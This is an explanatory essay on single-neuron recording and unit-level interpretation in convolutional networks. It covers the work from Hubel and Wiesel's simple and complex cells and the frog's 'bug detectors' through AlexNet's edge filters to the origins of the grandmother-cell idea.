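# Feature visualisation and the search for concept neurons, from Hubel and Wiesel's edge detectors to convolutional networks

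## Cells, network units and what it means to respond to something

A nerve cell in the visual part of the brain fires more for some sights than for others. Similarly, a unit in an artificial neural network, a small computing element, outputs a larger number for some images than for others. Physiologists have studied the responses of single cells since the first half of the twentieth century, and computer scientists now study single units in the same way. They show a unit pictures and note which ones produce the largest output, or they compute the picture that would maximise it, a technique called feature visualisation. Both fields have reported striking findings, such as human cells that fire for one celebrity and a network unit that responds to Spider-Man. How far a finding in one field applies to the other depends on what a response is in each.

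Many authors also call network units neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Using "neuron" and "cell" only for brains and "unit" only for networks avoids assuming the disputed likeness between them.

Edgar Adrian published recordings from single nerve fibres in 1928, and Hartline introduced the receptive field, for cells of the retina, in 1938. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published their recordings from the cat's visual cortex in 1959 and 1962. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates Fukushima's Neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, to 1980; the first convolutional network trained by backpropagation to read handwritten digits, to 1989; and the success of AlexNet, to 2012. Feucht and Bau (2024),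 in *Neuron Interpretation*, date the report of human cells selective for particular people to 2005 and Erhan's proposal for computing a unit's preferred image to 2009. The report on similarly selective "multimodal" units in OpenAI's model CLIP followed in 2021.

### Recording from one cell

A neuron signals with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Each spike drives current through the fluid around the cell, and a microelectrode, a fine wire with its tip in that fluid, picks up the change in voltage. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel made their microelectrodes from sharpened tungsten coated in lacquer. They worked on 24 anaesthetised cats and immobilised the eyes so that a spot of light stayed on the same patch of retina. They studied 45 of several hundred cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

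Because the electrode tip lies outside the cell, it also picks up signals from neighbouring cells. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes how laboratories separate these signals. Software filters the voltage trace, for example to keep frequencies between 300 and 3,000 cycles per second, and marks each point where the trace crosses a threshold, typically three to five times the estimated noise. It cuts out two or three milliseconds around each crossing and groups the cut-outs by shape, since a spike's shape depends on the cell's form and on its distance and orientation from the tip. Each clean group counts as one neuron. If spikes in a group are less than 2.5 milliseconds apart, the group must contain more than one cell, because one neuron cannot fire again so soon.

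Sorting errors can create false discoveries. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring cells in the human hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, fire to unrelated concepts. If the sorting software merges two of these cells, they look like a single cell that responds to two unrelated concepts.

Electrode recordings also sample cells unevenly. According to *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, researchers can tell cells apart up to about 50 micrometres from the electrode tip and cannot detect their spikes beyond about 140. Even close to the tip, they miss cells that fire very rarely. A cell that responds to very few things is silent most of the time, so the most selective cells are among the easiest to miss. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reduced the problem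 by showing the cat stationary and moving patterns while they advanced the electrode, which let them find cells that do not fire spontaneously.

A cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces divided by the time over which they are counted. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 study of lightly anaesthetised cats, cells fired at about 0.1 to 10 spikes a second when the light did not change. A response is a change from this resting rate. If a cell fires twice a second at rest and twenty times a second while a bar of light is on, its response to the bar is a rise of eighteen spikes a second. A fall is also a response, but it is hard to detect in a cell with a resting rate of 0.1 spikes a second.

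A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can influence the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel mapped receptive fields by shining a spot of light one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, on one place after another. The light increased firing in some places and reduced it in others, where the cell gave a burst when the light went off. Most fields in the striate cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, contained both kinds of region, and a steady spot covering the whole field usually had no effect because the regions cancelled each other out. An experimenter who has located a cell's receptive field therefore knows where to put a stimulus, but not which stimulus will work.

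### A convolutional network, step by step

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with one number per pixel. The network's basic operation is convolution, which Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. It uses a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights. The computer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation at each new position. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. A filter *k* pixels wide fits into an image *i* pixels wide in (*i* − *k*) + 1 positions, so a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image gives a 2 × 2 map.

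Suppose a 3 × 3 filter in which every row is −1, 0, 1 is applied to a 4 × 4 grey image in which every row is 0, 0, 0, 1, dark with a bright right-hand column. In the left-hand positions the filter covers only zeros, so the sum is 0. In the right-hand positions each of the three rows contributes 1, so the sum is 3. Both rows of the resulting map are therefore 0, 3, and the large values mark a change from dark to bright. If the image rows are 1, 1, 1, 0 instead, the right-hand sums are −3.

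The rectifier then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The −3 becomes 0, so this filter now gives the same output for a bright-to-dark edge as for a blank picture. Without a step of this kind, a stack of convolutions could do no more than a single one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Pooling then shrinks the map. In max pooling, the computer divides the map into patches and keeps the largest number in each, which in the first example is 3. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so that the image rows read 0, 0, 1, 1, both rows of the map change to 3, 3, but the pooled value is still 3. Small shifts of the input often leave the pooled output unchanged.

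A convolutional layer applies many filters to the same input and produces one map for each. The filters of the next layer run over all these maps together, so they can combine, for example, a vertical edge with a horizontal edge just above it. Each number in a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the image, called its receptive field. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, the patch measures 5 × 5 pixels; with a 2 × 2 pooling step between the layers, it measures 8 × 8. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the network has fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last layer has one output unit per category. AlexNet had eight layers and assigned photographs to a thousand categories. The training procedure, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly in the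 direction that reduces the error. AlexNet was trained this way on more than a million labelled photographs.

In a fully connected layer, a unit is one weighted sum followed by the rectifier, and the result is its activation. Feucht and Bau give the example of a unit with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, whose activation is 0.666. In a convolutional layer, most of the studies they discuss treat a filter and its whole feature map as one unit, but some researchers use "unit" to mean a single position in the map.

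Treating a whole filter as one unit still requires reducing its activation map to a single number. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) and *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) both use the average over the map. The average can hide the difference between a strong response in one place and a weak response everywhere. For example, a map with values 4, 0, 0, 0 and one with values 1, 1, 1, 1 both give an activation of 1.

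A cell in the visual cortex has a receptive field in one place, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights across the entire image. Lindsay notes that the cortex does not share weights in this way, even though cells with the same preferred orientation occur all over the visual field. A whole filter is therefore more like a population of similar cells than a single cell, which is closer to one position in the filter's output map. Researchers can also read every activation in a network exactly, for any number of images, while an electrode records only a few cells, often for only a few hours.

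### Selectivity and invariance

Selectivity is the degree to which a cell or unit responds to some things and not to others. Morcos and colleagues measure it for classes of images with an index modelled on those of physiology:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the unit's mean activation for the class that drives it most, and *b* is its mean activation across all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 across the other classes scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and a score of 1 means it is active for only one.

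A score just below 1 can be misleading. Suppose a network distinguishes a thousand classes, and one of its units has an average response of 10 for dogs, 10 for teapots and 0 for the remaining 998. Its mean response over the 999 classes other than dogs is about 0.01, which gives an index of 0.998. The unit therefore looks selective for dogs, though it responds just as strongly to teapots. Low scores can mislead too, because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, a unit with a little information about every class scores low.

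Invariance means keeping the same response to a thing when it moves, turns or changes size. Invariance and selectivity can each occur without the other. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple are selective but not invariant. They respond to a slit of light at a particular orientation and place, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees, or moving it to a neighbouring part of the receptive field, usually weakens the response greatly. A unit whose activation is the average brightness of the picture would be invariant but not selective, because its activation would stay the same if a cup moved across the picture or if an equally bright dog replaced the cup. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells combine the two properties to some extent, since they keep their preferred orientation while the exact position of the slit matters much less.

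Selectivity and invariance are separate by definition but may still go together in practice. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that they do in the monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. The more selective cells there also better preserved their preferences among shapes when size, position or orientation changed, which is evidence against a trade-off. This is only a tendency across cells, and preserving preferences is a weaker kind of invariance than an unchanged response. An experimenter who finds a cell that fires for one photograph of a cup therefore still has to try other photographs of the cup.

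### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Selectivity is a property of a single cell, while a code is the way a population of cells represents things. In a local code, each cell represents one thing. In a sparse code, only a small share of the cells respond to any one thing. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many cells, and each of those cells helps represent many things. The table gives one example of each code for four cells, A to D, with 1 for a cell that fires and 0 for a silent one.

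| Object shown | Local code (A B C D) | Sparse code (A B C D) | Distributed code (A B C D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| House | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Tree | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 |

With four cells, "sparse" can only mean that two are active, but in a brain it would mean that a small fraction of a very large number are. The boundaries between these kinds of code are not sharp, and a local code is the extreme case of a sparse one.

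The schemes differ in capacity and robustness. Four cells can represent four objects if each object has its own cell, six if each has its own pair, and sixteen if every on-off pattern can be used. If cell D is destroyed, the local code has no response left for the tree, but in the other two columns the four objects still produce four different patterns over A, B and C.

What an experimenter recording from cell A can infer from a burst of spikes depends on the code. Under the local code the burst means a cup, under the sparse code a cup or a tree, and under the distributed code anything except a dog. But if the experimenter shows only the cup, the dog and the house, cell A fires for the cup alone under the sparse code, exactly as it would under the local code. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) proposes that highly selective units should be consistent with a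 local code and unselective ones with a distributed code, with a large range in between. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but a short list of test objects can make a population look more local than it is.

### From "responds most" to "uses"

Interpretations of single cells and units move through four claims:

1. The unit responds most to X.
2. The unit responds only to X.
3. The unit represents X.
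4. The system uses the unit to deal with X.

The claim that a unit responds most to X depends on which pictures researchers tried and which description they chose. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, but the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

The claim that a unit responds only to X covers every picture it has not been tested on. One unit in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, detected human faces but was found to respond to lions' faces as well. Other units may also respond to X, though it is easy to assume that none do. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image computed to activate the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, and that such an image can activate another unit in the layer more than its target.

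"Represents" also describes a unit's role. If a unit represents X, its activation stands for X in the rest of the system, and an activation without X is a mistake. A unit may respond only to X in every test and still not represent X. For example, a unit that responds only to ski slopes in a photograph collection may be responding to large white areas, and testing it on a picture of a whitewashed wall could show this. A unit can also represent something without responding to it exclusively. In the distributed column of the table, cell A helps to represent the cup but also fires for two other objects.

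Whether the system uses the unit is a causal question, so the most direct test is to intervene. In ablation, researchers switch off the unit, or destroy the cell, and measure what changes. Morcos and colleagues did this in image-classifying networks and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal hurt performance. Lindsay cites similar evidence, obtained without ablation, that how strongly a unit responds to images of a category is not tightly correlated with its role in assigning images to that category. A network can also depend on a unit that responds to X no more than to anything else, so showing that the system uses a unit does not show that the unit is selective.

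## Edge detectors in the cat's cortex and in convolutional networks

### Bug detectors in the frog's retina

Physiologists described single visual cells in frogs as detectors of particular things before they described cells in cats that way. Frogs hunt by sight. According to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), a frog will starve surrounded by motionless food but will leap at any object the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one. Signals leave the frog's eye through the retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, whose half a million fibres form the optic nerve.

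Barlow's *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (1953) studied ganglion cells that fire briefly both when a spot of light comes on and when it goes off. Light at the edge of the receptive field weakened the response to light at the centre, so these "on-off" cells seemed to measure differences in brightness within the field. They were also very sensitive to movement. Their fields were about the size of a fly at the frog's striking distance, and Barlow concluded that they act as fly detectors.

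Lettvin and colleagues doubted that spots of light were the right stimulus, reasoning that if the retina picks out patterns that matter to a frog, experimenters should show the frog such patterns. They placed the frog in front of the hollow side of a 14-inch grey aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects over the surface with a magnet held behind it. They used an electrode to record from optic nerve fibres or from the fibres' endings in the brain. Most fibres fell into four groups. The first fired when a sharp edge entered the receptive field and stayed there, the second when a small dark object with a curved outline did, the third when any edge moved, and the fourth when the light dimmed.

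The experimenters found the fibres that responded to small dark objects, which they named net convexity detectors, the most remarkable. Such a fibre, with a field about 7 degrees across, did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide that moved through the field with a straight side in front, but responded well if a corner went first. It responded to objects of 3 degrees or less and, if the object stopped inside the field, kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness silenced it. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass seven inches from the frog's eye, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

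Given these results, Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". Their general rule was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most, which goes from "responds most to X" to "represents X" without separate evidence for the second claim. Their tests did go well beyond finding the most effective stimulus, since they showed that lighting and background made little difference and that straight edges did not excite the fibres. But the objects that drove the fibres were discs on magnets, not bugs, and "a small dark object that moves against its background" fits the results equally well. The experiments also did not test whether a frog needs these fibres to catch its food. Physiologists later found cells with similar properties in the retinas of many other vertebrates, including primates, so the response is not limited to animals that live on insects.

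Other physiologists objected to the names. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina by Barlow, Hill and Levick. They agreed with much of what Lettvin's group had proposed but added, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units".

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalled that he and Keffer Hartline, who had both recorded from frog ganglion cells, also believed little of the report when it appeared. Hartline was particularly surprised by the claim that some cells respond to movement in one direction but not the other. Barlow then remembered seeing hints of this himself while testing whether ganglion cells respond only to the directions of movement that a frog's eyes reflexively follow. They did not, and he had paid little attention to the few cells that seemed to favour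 some other direction. He became fully convinced only when he and Hill found directional cells in the rabbit, a result they reported in 1963.

The wider field was slow to take notice. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, reports that the organisers of a 1959 meeting on sensory communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Lettvin worked, invited Barlow but not Lettvin. Barlow arranged for some of the participants to watch experiments in Lettvin's laboratory, and the editors added a paper by Lettvin's group to the end of the proceedings.

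### Simple cells in the cat's cortex

Researchers knew far less about single cells in the cortex. Wurtz (2009) notes that they usually recorded visual activity from the human scalp or the surface of the cat's cortex. Hubel and Wiesel pointed out in 1962 that surface recordings cannot separate regions smaller than about one square millimetre. Other laboratories had recorded from single cells in the cat's striate cortex but had stimulated the eye only with diffuse light, and about half of the cells they found responded to it.

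Hubel and Wiesel planned to map cortical cells with small spots of light, as Stephen Kuffler had mapped the cat's ganglion cells. A ganglion cell's receptive field has a round centre and a surrounding ring. In an on-centre cell, light on the centre raises the firing rate and light on the ring lowers it; in an off-centre cell, the effects are reversed. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, have the same kind of field.

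Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that for about a month the cortical cells did not respond to spots or rings. He and Wiesel then found an effective stimulus by accident. To project a dark spot, they used a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. They had worked on one cell for hours with almost no result when it began to fire rapidly as they slid the glass into their instrument. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only within a narrow range of orientations. They spent months making sure that this was not an optical artefact. In Hubel's view, the best evidence was that cells recorded one after another in the same electrode track had different preferred orientations, because a flaw in the optics would have favoured the same orientation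 in all of them.

One cell in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 study shows why spots of light had worked so badly. The cell responded weakly when a spot one degree across was shone on the centre of its receptive field. When the same spot was shone to one side, the cell responded only weakly, as the light went off. A spot eight degrees across, which covered the whole field, had no effect. But the cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long. A horizontal slit of the same size had no effect, although it also crossed the centre.

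The map of the cell's receptive field explains why it responded to a vertical slit of light but not to a horizontal one. Light excited the cell in a tall, narrow strip of the field and inhibited it on both sides. The vertical slit filled the strip and left the sides dark. The horizontal slit covered a small piece of the strip and larger pieces of the inhibitory regions, so the effects cancelled. As the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum.

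In the 1962 study, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in forty anaesthetised cats and classed 233 as simple. They called a cell simple if its field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, the effects of light added up within each region, regions of opposite type counteracted each other, and a map of the regions predicted the cell's response to other shapes. The boundaries between regions were straight and parallel, whereas the boundary in a ganglion cell's field is circular. Depending on the layout, the best stimulus was a bright slit, a dark bar or an edge (a straight border between light and dark). The preferred orientation could be vertical, horizontal or oblique, and none of these seemed more common than the others.

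Anaesthesia could have affected these results. When Hubel and Wiesel deepened it, the responses became weaker, but any cell that still responded required the same shape, orientation and speed of movement. Hubel's earlier recordings from waking cats had also shown that diffuse light has little effect on cortical cells, so anaesthesia did not cause the weak response to diffuse light.

Hubel and Wiesel's count of 233 simple cells is uncertain, because they studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study. Mapping every field completely would have taken too long. They also warned that new varieties were "continually appearing" and that their list of types was unlikely to give anything like a complete picture of the striate cortex.

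### Complex cells and the proposed wiring

The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots either did not affect them or gave mixed responses everywhere in the field, so a map made with spots did not predict which other stimuli would drive the cell. Hubel and Wiesel had to find the best stimulus by trial and error, projecting many shapes on a screen, which took several hours for some cells.

One complex cell responded to vertical edges over a region about 16 degrees wide. Wherever the edge fell in that region, the cell fired when the light came on if the left side was brighter, and when the light went off if the right side was brighter. A rectangle of light covering the whole field had no effect. Another cell responded only weakly to anything the projector could produce, but it fired strongly when the experimenters put a black object, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. A horizontal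 dark strip drove the cell at any height in a field of 5 by 5 degrees, but tilting the strip by more than 10 degrees stopped the response.

Complex cells tolerate changes of position, but they are not just simple cells with larger regions. One cell responded to a horizontal slit anywhere in the upper half of its field. Its response fell rapidly as the slit became wider, whereas a simple cell with a region that large would have responded more strongly.

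Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-step wiring scheme to account for both types:

1. A simple cell receives excitatory connections from many geniculate cells whose on-centres lie along a straight line. A slit of light on that line activates all of them at once, while a slit at another angle activates only a few.
2. A complex cell receives excitatory connections from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions. Wherever a suitable edge falls within the larger field, it activates some of these simple cells, and they excite the complex cell.

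In Barlow's restatement, the first step works roughly like a logical "and" and the second like an "or". Both steps only add up inputs, but a cell's threshold can make the sum behave in either way. If a cell has four equal inputs and fires only when all four are active, it is selective, because it needs a complete line. If one active input is enough, the cell responds to a line in any of four places, which makes it invariant to the line's position among them.

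The evidence for the scheme was indirect. Complex cells had larger receptive fields than simple cells on average. They were rare in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, where most geniculate fibres end and simple cells were plentiful. Cells with the same preferred orientation were stacked in columns running down through the cortex, so the cells the scheme connects are close together. But nobody had recorded from both a complex cell and the cells that feed it, and Hubel and Wiesel called their proposals "obviously tentative". In his 1981 lecture, Hubel said the exact connections behind orientation selectivity were still unknown.

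Directional responses posed another difficulty. About half of complex cells fire much more for movement in one direction than in the other. Hubel and Wiesel had usually been able to explain such differences in simple cells by unequal inhibitory or excitatory regions on the two sides of the field. Barlow and Levick (1965) found that this kind of explanation fails in the rabbit's retina, where a map of on and off regions does not predict the preferred direction. They proposed that inhibitory cells block the response to movement in the opposite direction. Hubel later accepted that directional complex cells probably need similar delayed inhibition, which a simple convergence of excitatory inputs does not provide.

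Hubel and Wiesel used the name "hypercomplex" for cells that respond to a short line but less, or not at all, to a longer one, because they thought these cells were the next stage after complex cells. Dreher then found cells that had the same preference for short lines but were otherwise simple cells. Hubel concluded that both simple and complex cells can have this property, now called end-stopping. End-stopped cells make up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the cells in the striate cortex and are not a third level of the hierarchy.

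The scheme nevertheless suggested how a brain might recognise whole shapes. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel imagined another cell that receives connections from several complex cells and so responds to a particular form despite changes in its position. But in 1965 they wrote, as quoted by Gross, that the transformations they had found in three visual areas "go only a short way toward accounting for the perception of shapes" met in everyday life. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended the hierarchy to cells for individual faces and objects.

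### Why one response does not identify an edge

The filter from the previous section, with −1, 0, 1 in every row, can stand in for a simple cell with an inhibitory region on the left and an excitatory one on the right. Its output for a nine-pixel patch is the sum of the right column minus the sum of the left column. The table shows this output for five patches, where 0 is black and larger numbers are brighter.

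| Patch | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, brightness 3 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 3 | 9 |
| Horizontal edge, brightness 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 | 0 |
| Even light, brightness 3 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 0 |
| Oblique edge, brightness 3 | 0 0 3 | 0 3 3 | 3 3 3 | 6 |
| Vertical edge, brightness 2 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 2 | 6 |

The first three rows reproduce the main properties of a simple cell. A vertical edge gives a large output. A horizontal edge of the same brightness and even light over the whole patch both give zero, because the two sides of the filter cancel.

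In the last two rows, the filter gives 6 for both the fainter vertical edge and the oblique edge. The vertical edge has the orientation that suits the filter best, but the oblique edge's stronger contrast makes up for its worse orientation. Someone who knew only this output could not tell which edge was present.

The same problem arises for a cell in the cortex. Its firing rate depends on a line's orientation, contrast, position, length and speed, and it varies even when the same stimulus is repeated. So when a cell fires at half its maximum rate, the cause may be a well-matched but faint line or a poorly matched but high-contrast one. A cell called a vertical-edge detector responds most strongly to vertical edges, but the animal may be looking at something else when the cell fires.

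A second filter removes the ambiguity in this example. It is the first filter rotated by a quarter turn, so it subtracts the top row from the bottom row. It gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the faint vertical edge and 9 − 3 = 6 for the oblique edge. The two filters together therefore give 6 and 0 for the vertical edge, and 6 and 6 for the oblique one. If either edge becomes twice as bright, both outputs double and their ratio stays the same, so the ratio indicates orientation regardless of brightness. Orientation therefore has to be read from both outputs together, even though each filter is selective for orientation on its own.

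Barlow suggested another interpretation of graded responses, in which a cell's firing rate may signal the degree of certainty that its "trigger feature", the pattern it detects, is present. For a cell that detects increases in light, he calculated the probability of the new amount of light if nothing had changed, and took the negative logarithm of that probability as the signal's strength. If the receptors have been absorbing 100 quanta, the smallest packets of light, in each interval, a count of 110 or more would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time, which gives a signal of about 0.8. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand intervals, which gives about 2.7.

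Barlow and Levick compared such calculations with the responses of two ganglion cells in the cat. The curves shared some features, but the real cells levelled off at about 100 spikes a second, which the calculation does not predict. Reading the response as certainty would explain why it is graded, but would not distinguish the two edges in the table, since an output of 6 would stand for the same certainty in both.

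### From the Neocognitron to AlexNet

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a computer program. His Neocognitron of 1980 alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. The S-cells are arranged in sheets, each of which acts like a convolutional filter, with the same weights at every position. A C-cell receives fixed connections from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one sheet and responds if any of them is active.

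Fukushima fixed this arrangement in advance but had the program learn the patterns. For each image, the program picked the S-cells that responded most strongly, strengthened the connections that had driven them, and copied the new weights to the rest of the sheet. The images had no labels. After many presentations of a handful of digits, units in the last layer each responded to one digit, even if it was moved or somewhat distorted.

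In the Neocognitron, alternating selective and pooling stages produced tolerance to changes of position, an effect Hubel and Wiesel had only argued for in words. This makes their scheme more plausible as an account of the cortex, because such stages are now known to be enough to produce the tolerance. The cat's cortex may still be wired differently, since other mechanisms might have the same effect.

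Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the local filters and repeated weights but changed the method of learning. Their 1989 network used backpropagation to set every filter so as to reduce errors in naming handwritten digits from postal codes. It received each digit directly as an image of 16 by 16 pixels, whereas an earlier system from the same group had worked from features computed in advance. The first layer had twelve filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Instead of using a separate pooling step, the network applied its filters at every second pixel, which also makes the next layer coarser. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread about 5 per cent of 2,007 new ones.

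Bruno Olshausen and David Field approached the matter from the side of the brain. In 1996 they asked whether the fields of simple cells could follow from a general principle, without any task such as naming digits. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and had a program describe each patch as a sum of small patterns. If *I* is the patch, φᵢ is the *i*-th pattern and *a*ᵢ is the amount of it in the patch, the program looked for patterns and amounts that minimise

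Σ (*I* − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the patch and its description over all the pixels, so it is small when the description is accurate. The function *S* is lowest when *a*ᵢ is zero and rises as *a*ᵢ moves away from zero, so the second term is small when the program uses few patterns at a time. The number λ sets how heavily this sparseness is weighted relative to accuracy.

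The program started from random patterns and ended with small stripes in many positions, sizes and orientations. When Olshausen and Field mapped the resulting units with single spots, as a physiologist would, they found fields that resembled those of simple cells. This is probably because natural scenes contain many edges. One well-placed stripe can describe a stretch of edge that would otherwise need many separate dots, so a program that must use few patterns does better with stripes.

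Fields like those of simple cells appeared when the program had to represent the photographs sparsely as well as accurately. The photographs alone do not guarantee such fields. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images, produces patterns that spread over the entire patch when applied to natural scenes.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, their 2012 photograph classifier, only to give the right label. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and their weights began as small random numbers. Because these filters act directly on pixels, a researcher can display each as a small picture. After training, many showed light and dark stripes at various orientations and widths, and others showed coloured blobs. The designers had divided the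 layer between two processors. In every training run, the filters on one processor came out mostly without colour and those on the other mostly coloured, whatever the random starting weights.

### What designers copied and what training found

AlexNet resembles the textbook account of the visual cortex in several ways. These similarities have different origins, and only some of them are evidence about brains.

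| Property | In the cat's cortex | Origin in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Each element receives input from a small part of the image | Measured with spots and slits | The designers' choice |
| The same features are detected all over the image | Cells with each orientation recur across the visual field | The designers' choice, through shared weights |
| Tolerance to small shifts | Measured in complex cells; the wiring behind it was inferred | The designers' choice, through pooling |
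| Selectivity for orientation | Measured in simple and complex cells | Training |

The first three similarities are not independent evidence, because a network built with local filters and pooling will have them whatever the brain is like. Pooling is weaker evidence still, because it copies a wiring scheme that Hubel and Wiesel called tentative. Citing pooling in AlexNet as support for that scheme would be circular.

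Orientation is different because training could have produced something else. Each first-layer filter in AlexNet has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and nothing in the design requires them to form stripes. Many filters formed stripes anyway, which is a real point of agreement with the cat's cortex. Olshausen and Field obtained the same kind of pattern with a different aim and no labels. Localisation is less clear. AlexNet's filters are small partly because they were designed to be only 11 pixels wide, whereas Olshausen and Field's patterns could have filled their image patches but became smaller.

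The agreement supports only the conclusion that oriented filters are a good first description of small pieces of natural scenes, and that both the cat's visual system and several artificial ones use them. It is poor evidence that any one of the artificial methods works as the brain does, because methods with very different aims produce the same result. A program that describes patches sparsely and a network that names photographs have little in common beyond the images and the gradual adjustment of weights. The agreement also doesn't show whether the cat's cells came from evolution, growth before birth or visual experience.

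The similarity between edge filters in the cortex and in a network is also weak evidence that the two are alike beyond the first layer, because two systems can begin with similar filters and combine them in different ways. Researchers have reported units that respond to curves in deeper layers of later networks, but a likeness between those units and cells in the brain needs its own evidence. A more direct method is to fit a network to the recorded responses of particular cells and test its predictions on new images.

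Even at the level of edges, the comparison leaves out much of what physiologists measured. In the cat, orientation selectivity appears only in the cortex, after two stages of cells with round fields. Hubel reports that in the monkey, the cortical layer where most geniculate fibres end also seems to consist entirely of cells with round fields, and nobody knew why this extra stage exists. AlexNet's striped filters, by contrast, act directly on the pixels. The cat's cells also respond to movement, often more strongly than to anything stationary, and some fire only when both eyes see the stimulus. AlexNet learned from single still photographs, so its filters could not learn to prefer a direction of movement or combine the views of two eyes.

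## The grandmother cell

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells has no obvious last step. If each stage of the visual system combines patterns from the stage before, a late stage could contain cells that respond to one particular person. Neuroscientists call such a hypothetical cell a grandmother cell. Gross defines it as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, which could be a single percept, such as the sight of a face, or a single concept. Most neuroscientists reject the idea, but the version they reject is often one that its supporters did not hold.

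### Lettvin's story

Jerome Lettvin, whose group described the "bug perceivers" in the frog's eye, introduced the term "grandmother cell" in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He told a story about a fictional neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who believes that specific cells contain ideas and looks for the ones for "mother". He finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down, seen from behind or drawn as a caricature. He removes all of them from his patient Portnoy, the mother-obsessed narrator of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

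The original idea therefore involved many cells per person, not just one. Portnoy could lose hundreds of his mother cells and still remember his mother, which is why the surgeon has to remove them all. Gross's definition likewise allows many cells with the same response properties.

The story is less clear about what the cells stand for. They respond to "a mother", which suggests any mother, yet after the operation Portnoy still understands what a mother is and has lost only the concept of his own. Removing the cells also gives Lettvin's surgeon better evidence than a recording could, because the effect shows that Portnoy's brain used them. Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells* (2016), likewise treat causal efficacy as part of the question.

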